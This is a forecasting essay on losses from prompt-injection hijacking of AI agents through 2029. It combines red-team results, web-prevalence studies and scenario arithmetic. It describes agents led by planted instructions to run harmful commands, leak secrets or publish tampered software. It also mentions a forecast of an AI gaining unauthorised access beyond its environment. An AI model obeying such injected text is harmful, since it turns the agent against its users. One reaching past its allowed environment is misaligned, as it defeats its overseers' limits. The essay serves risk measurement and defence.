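Some customers demand more than a good score. In *Deliverance AI’s CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling their agents, said that "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." His company therefore designed the system on the assumption that one will get through. An administrator approves each agent's tools, important steps can require a named person's signature, and the system blocks requests if a safety check stops working. Banks remain accountable when their agents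 fail, and Britain's financial regulator has warned that companies building agents may need its authorisation.

McNeil has a product to sell, but banks would plausibly pay for strict limits on agents, since they already employ people to manage this kind of risk. Consumers and small businesses don't, and few of them would pay for an assistant that keeps asking for signatures.

### Where the forecasts differ

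Few people in this debate expect perfect prevention or deny that the best models have improved. Most of the remaining disagreement is about four questions that researchers could answer with better data.

| Question | Pessimists expect | Optimists expect |
|---|---|---|
| After reasonable checks, how often does a false request still look the same as a genuine one? | Often, and more so as agents take on broader jobs | Rarely, because records and clear instructions settle most cases |
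| Does training against a developer's own attacker protect against other attackers? | Only until somebody builds a better attacker | Mostly, and more with each round |
| Do fixes reach agents before ordinary criminals can find the same attacks? | Only at companies that take security seriously | Usually, because developers update hosted agents themselves |
| Does the damage from a hijacking grow faster than the success rate falls? | Yes, because customers want agents that can do more | No, because costly incidents and demanding customers will limit permissions |

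The evidence on the second question is mixed. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks OpenAI had kept out of its training, but a better-trained version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in most of the scenarios where Claude Sonnet 5 had looked safe. A fair test would need an attacker built without the model developer's involvement and given the same budget each year.

The third depends largely on how many agents run on hosted models and how quickly the owners of the other agents install updates. Researchers could measure both without attacking anything.

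The fourth could decide the outcome even if the optimists are right about everything else. If the success rate falls to a tenth of its current level while the average damage from a successful attack rises twentyfold, the average loss per attempted attack doubles.

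## What forecast do the trends support?

Total losses from agent hijacking will probably rise by the end of 2029, because agents will read much more untrusted content than they do now. Whether the average loss per item they read will also rise is harder to predict. It depends mostly on how quickly the success rate of real attacks falls, which nobody measures directly. But we can calculate how quickly that rate would have to fall for defenders to keep up, and compare that with recent progress.

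### Turning the loss formula into growth rates

The formula for expected yearly loss multiplies exposure, the share of content carrying an attack (its prevalence), the success rate and the damage per success. Yearly changes in these quantities multiply in the same way. If a growth factor is this year's value divided by last year's, then:

growth in total loss = growth in exposure × growth in prevalence × growth in success rate × growth in damage

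Suppose that in one year exposure quadruples, prevalence doubles, the success rate halves and damage rises by 50%. Total loss then grows sixfold (4 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 6). Loss per item, which leaves out exposure, grows by a factor of 1.5, so attacks would outpace defences that year.

Growth factors are easier to estimate than levels. A survey that misses nine out of ten malicious pages will underestimate their prevalence by a factor of ten, but its growth factor will still be right if it misses the same proportion every year.

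We need starting levels only to get a sense of scale. As an illustration, suppose that an agent reads 10,000 items a year, that one in 100,000 carries an attack and that 1% of attacks succeed:

10,000 × 1/100,000 × 1% = 0.001 hijackings per agent per year

Ten million such agents would suffer 10,000 hijackings a year. At $500 each, the total loss would be $5 million.

The prevalence figure is the least reliable of these. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild: An Empirical Study of Prevalence, Techniques, and Objectives*, Khodayari and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000. Most of these injections were meant to disrupt, detect or turn away AI programs that copy websites. Of the 15,387 injections they collected in total, only 157 tried to make an agent run a harmful command and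 13 tried to extract secrets. If those proportions hold for the 1.2 billion addresses, roughly one page in 10 million carries either kind of attack.

Other evidence points to a much higher figure. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that long malicious texts made up nearly 1% of the prompts it observed in May. Check Point sells security products, and its figure covers prompts, while the one-in-100,000 estimate covers web pages. Still, that estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more in either direction.

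The 1% success rate has better support. Khodayari and colleagues tested real injections on 13 models. The models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the page's structure was intact.

### How fast would the success rate have to fall?

The time horizons METR measures are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If the number of items an agent reads grew at the same rate, the agent in the example would read 100,000 items next year, and the attack success rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% to keep the number of hijackings constant. After three years it would read 10 million items, and the success rate would have to be 0.001%. If the prevalence of attacks also doubled every year, the success rate would have to fall twentyfold a year.

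An earlier estimate in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) would require slightly less. It put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, or about sevenfold growth a year.

The amount agents read will probably grow more slowly than either estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon depends on how long a human expert would need for a task, which has no fixed relationship to how much an agent reads. A mathematical proof that would take an expert a day might not require the agent to read any web pages. Much of what an agent reads on a long task is also its own earlier work or the user's files. People mostly give agents tasks well below the limit of what the agents can do.

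Cost should also slow the growth in how much agents read. If each item contains 2,000 tokens and the agent reads it once, 10,000 items a year cost $160 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million tokens. Ten million items would cost $160,000. Few people would pay that for one agent, so the number of items an agent reads can keep growing tenfold a year only if prices fall nearly as fast.

The growth of time horizons may slow too. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown. Even so, a yearly doubling in how much each agent reads seems a more reasonable central guess than a tenfold increase.

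### How fast are people adopting agents?

There appears to be no reliable public count of the agents in use, so any estimate of their growth has to rely on indirect evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) said in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

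Most of those people were using chatbots, which often only give answers. The number of users can't keep doubling for long, since 700 million is already about a twelfth of humanity. But the number of agents can keep doubling after user growth slows, because people who already use AI may let it act for them, and one person can run several agents.

Spending is another rough guide. The research company Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend 83% more on securing AI in 2026 than in 2025, and another 68.7% more in 2027, for a total of almost $4.8 billion. But spending could also rise because companies are more worried, even if they use no more agents. Check Point found that organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without official approval, so companies' own records would probably undercount their agents.

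These figures are compatible with the number of agents doubling each year, though they don't establish it.

### Three scenarios for 2029

All three scenarios start from the illustrative example and run for three years. The number of agents, the number of items each agent reads and the prevalence of attacks double every year, so each grows eightfold.

The best evidence on how fast prevalence is growing comes from Google, which scanned several versions of a large web archive with the same method. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and would triple in a year if that rate continued (1.32^4 ≈ 3). Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, and Underhill reported that criminals are building tools for such attacks. But the scenarios assume slower growth, because one three-month rise is a weak basis for a trend and most of what Google found looked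 like pranks and experiments.

They differ in what happens to the success rate and to damage:

- **Falling success.** The success rate falls fivefold a year, and damage per hijacking triples over the three years as people trust agents with more. On Gray Swan's static benchmark, single-attempt success fell from 0.6% to 0.1% between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, about three months apart. This scenario assumes a slightly smaller improvement only once a year.
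- **Flat success.** Damage also triples, but better attacks cancel out better defences. The original Shade attacker's results against coding agents barely changed between the same two models, from 9.70% to 9.26%.
- **Capped damage.** The success rate stays flat, but architectural defences such as spending limits and restricted outgoing connections reduce the average damage to $50.

| | 2026 | Falling success | Flat success | Capped damage |
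|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 million | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Items each agent reads | 10,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Attacks per 100,000 items | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Success rate | 1% | 0.008% | 1% | 1% |
| Damage per success | $500 | $1,500 | $1,500 | $50 |
| Hijackings per agent | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Total hijackings | 10,000 | 41,000 | 5.1 million | 5.1 million |
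| Total loss | $5 million | $61 million | $7.7 billion | $256 million |
| Loss per item | 0.005 cents | 0.001 cents | 0.12 cents | 0.004 cents |

Total loss rises in every scenario, but loss per item that agents read rises only if the attack success rate stays flat and nothing limits the damage. If damage is capped, there are hundreds of times as many hijackings as in 2026, but loss per item is slightly lower.

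The 2029 figures are only as good as the assumptions, so they need ranges. Suppose that the growth in the number of agents could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the growth in reading per agent by a factor of 4, and the growth in prevalence and the change in damage by a factor of 3 each. For the success rate, allow a factor of 5 in the falling-success scenario and 2 in the others. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error factor F is given by:

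ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

where each f is one of the separate error factors. For loss per item in the falling-success scenario, these are 3, 5 and 3, so F is about 9.

| | Falling success | Flat success | Capped damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per item, compared with 2026 | 0.2 times (0.02 to 1.8) | 24 times (4 to 130) | 0.8 times (0.15 to 4) |
| Total loss in 2029 | $61 million ($4 million to $0.9 billion) | $7.7 billion ($0.8 billion to $77 billion) | $256 million ($26 million to $2.6 billion) |

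The dollar ranges are calculated from 2026 starting figures that may be wrong. The changes in loss per item don't depend on those figures, so they are more useful as a forecast.

### What drives the result

The success rate matters most. It is the only difference between the falling-success and flat-success scenarios, and it changes the loss 125-fold. Damage has the next largest effect, with a thirtyfold difference between the flat-success and capped-damage scenarios. Growth in reading affects only the total loss, not the loss per item, though it attracts more attention.

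If prevalence grows eightfold and damage triples over three years, the success rate has to fall 24-fold in that time to keep loss per item constant. That is about 2.9-fold a year, far less than the tenfold fall needed to keep hijackings per agent constant if the amount agents read grew as fast as their time horizons.

Recent progress is close to that rate or above it, depending on the test. Results on the static benchmark improved sixfold in a few months. The flat result from the original Shade is weaker evidence than it looks, because an older model answered nearly all the requests. With probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate fell from 34% against Fable 5 to 13% against Fable 5.1, a 2.7-fold drop in one release. However, that comparison used the same attacker both times. Real attackers will also improve, and the forecast depends on how often they succeed against improved defences.

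The scenarios probably understate the difference between good and bad outcomes. Attacks that keep working attract more criminals, so the prevalence of attacks would grow faster if their success rate stayed flat than if it fell.

Capping the average damage is also difficult because a few very costly hijackings can raise it sharply. If one hijacking in 10,000 costs $1 million, those cases alone add $100 to the average, twice the scenario's total average of $50. Limits on ordinary agents would achieve little unless companies also limited the few agents that can move large sums or publish software to thousands of people.

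### Which agents are likely to get safer?

The outlook differs enough between kinds of agent that an average would be misleading. Each percentage below is a judgement of the probability that loss per item will be higher at the end of 2029 than in 2026.

For hosted coding agents, the chance that attacks outpace defences is about 30%. Developers can update these agents quickly, most of their work can be done in a sandbox, and successful attacks on the leading models have become rare in static tests. The main danger is a rare but damaging attack, such as one that makes an agent publish a tampered program. Settings that save money can also make an agent more vulnerable. According to Anthropic, turning off extended thinking raised the stronger Shade attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 from 19% to 40%.

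The odds for browser and computer-use agents are closer to even, at about 45%. These agents have improved quickly. Anthropic checked the successful attacks in its latest browser test by hand, and all were in low-severity scenarios. But the agents read pages anyone can publish, and they often work inside accounts the user is already logged into. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that agents facing public channels are more exposed to untrusted input than agents working inside an organisation. A rise in malicious web pages would therefore affect browser and computer-use agents first.

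For self-hosted agents on weaker models, the chance is about 75%. Most of the rival models in Anthropic's comparison were far easier to hijack than Claude, and an owner may not replace a model for years. Some improvements are simple. Khodayari and colleagues' results suggest that passing a web page to the model with its structure intact, instead of as plain text, can prevent many hijackings. But each owner has to learn about such changes and make them.

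### What have other people forecast?

Few people have published forecasts about agent hijacking, and most of those concern 2025 or cover a much wider range of incidents.

Matthew Jagielski (2025), a researcher in machine-learning security, asked colleagues what was the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year, and published the answers in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*. Twelve people named malicious code and eleven named stolen data. Several didn't expect much harm. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich predicted that criminals would find easier and more profitable attacks. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University guessed that damages would be below $10 million by the end of 2025, because people wouldn't give agents enough access. Zhang's guess looks right so far, since there is no well-documented public record of a loss from that year, although undetected data thefts could change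 that.

Participants on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, considered small incidents likely. In July 2025 they gave an 86% chance that a computer-use agent would fall for a phishing attack or scam that year and give away login details or lose money (*Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack*). Another market, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?*, gave a 70% chance to a prompt injection incident in a working product. It required confirmation that the injection was deliberate and affected other users, but the effect could be as minor as getting somebody banned from a chat room. These odds don't conflict with Zhang's guess, because a single minor case would have been enough to resolve either market as "yes".

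Two other questions are related but not specific to hijacking. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* stood at 55% for the end of 2029 when last recorded in July 2025. The AI's actions must directly cause the incident, which must not have been possible without the AI. The Binance theft was large enough, but whether it would qualify depends on what the investigators find about the company's AI tool. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 14 people forecast when an AI would gain unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment, and their median date was July 2028. Such access could happen without any attacker.

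Gartner made the longest-range forecasts. In April, it predicted that 15% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It also predicted that 25% would have at least five minor ones by 2028, up from 9%. Gartner blamed immature security practices around the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and advised companies to avoid any use that combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

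Gartner's figures rise from 3% to 15% over four years, or about 1.5-fold a year. If the number of items each application read doubled every year, the rate of major incidents per item would fall by about a quarter a year. The figures are therefore compatible with defences outpacing attacks, provided that the damage from each incident doesn't grow too quickly. They also cover every kind of security incident, not just agent hijacking.

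In August, Gartner predicted that by 2029 more than half of successful attacks on agents would exploit access-control weaknesses and prompt injection. Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* words this more narrowly, as attacks that use an injection to exploit access control. Both versions predict a share of successful attacks, so they don't forecast how many there will be.

A better forecast would rely on separate expert estimates of each growth factor. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to collect such estimates for other AI risks, using a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence and keeping the same experts for every part of the model. But participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that experts were scarce, expensive to consult and rarely familiar with both AI development and the area of risk. They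 also doubted that skilled general forecasters could replace experts on such technical questions.

### What would change this forecast?

New data could show within about a year which scenario is closest to reality. The thresholds in this table are judgements, but each is far enough from the latest evidence that crossing it would be informative.

| Indicator | Latest evidence | Would favour attackers | Would favour defenders |
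|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious injections on the public web | Up 32% in three months | More than triple in a year | Less than 1.5 times in a year |
| Success of the year's best adaptive attacker against a leading coding agent with safeguards | 12.8% of attempts | Above 10% at the end of 2027 | Below 3% at the end of 2027 |
| Success within 15 attempts against most other companies' models | 24% to 53% | Above 20% at the end of 2027 | Below 5% at the end of 2027 |
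| Confirmed cases of loss from planted instructions | One probable case | At least 20 in 2027 | Fewer than 3 in 2027 |
| Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off | A quarter | More than half | Less than a tenth |

The adaptive test deserves the most weight because the result depends mostly on the success rate. Its threshold is 3% because, at the break-even rate of a 2.9-fold fall per year, the success rate would drop from 12.8% in September 2026 to about 3% by the end of 2027. The test has to use the best attacker available at the time, not the 2026 version of Shade.

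The break-even point depends on how fast malicious content grows. If it tripled every year instead of doubling, the attack success rate would have to fall about 4.3-fold a year to keep the loss per item constant.

Confirmed losses are the most direct evidence but will arrive last. Counting separate cases is better than adding up the money, because one large theft could exceed all other recorded losses combined. The OECD's incident monitor is a useful starting point, although someone has to check that each entry involves a real victim.

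Developers of hosted agents could fill the largest gap in the data by publishing how many outside items their agents read and how many of those their filters flag. If the number of items each agent reads grows more than fourfold a year, the forecast for total losses would rise well above the central figures here, even if each item became safer to read.
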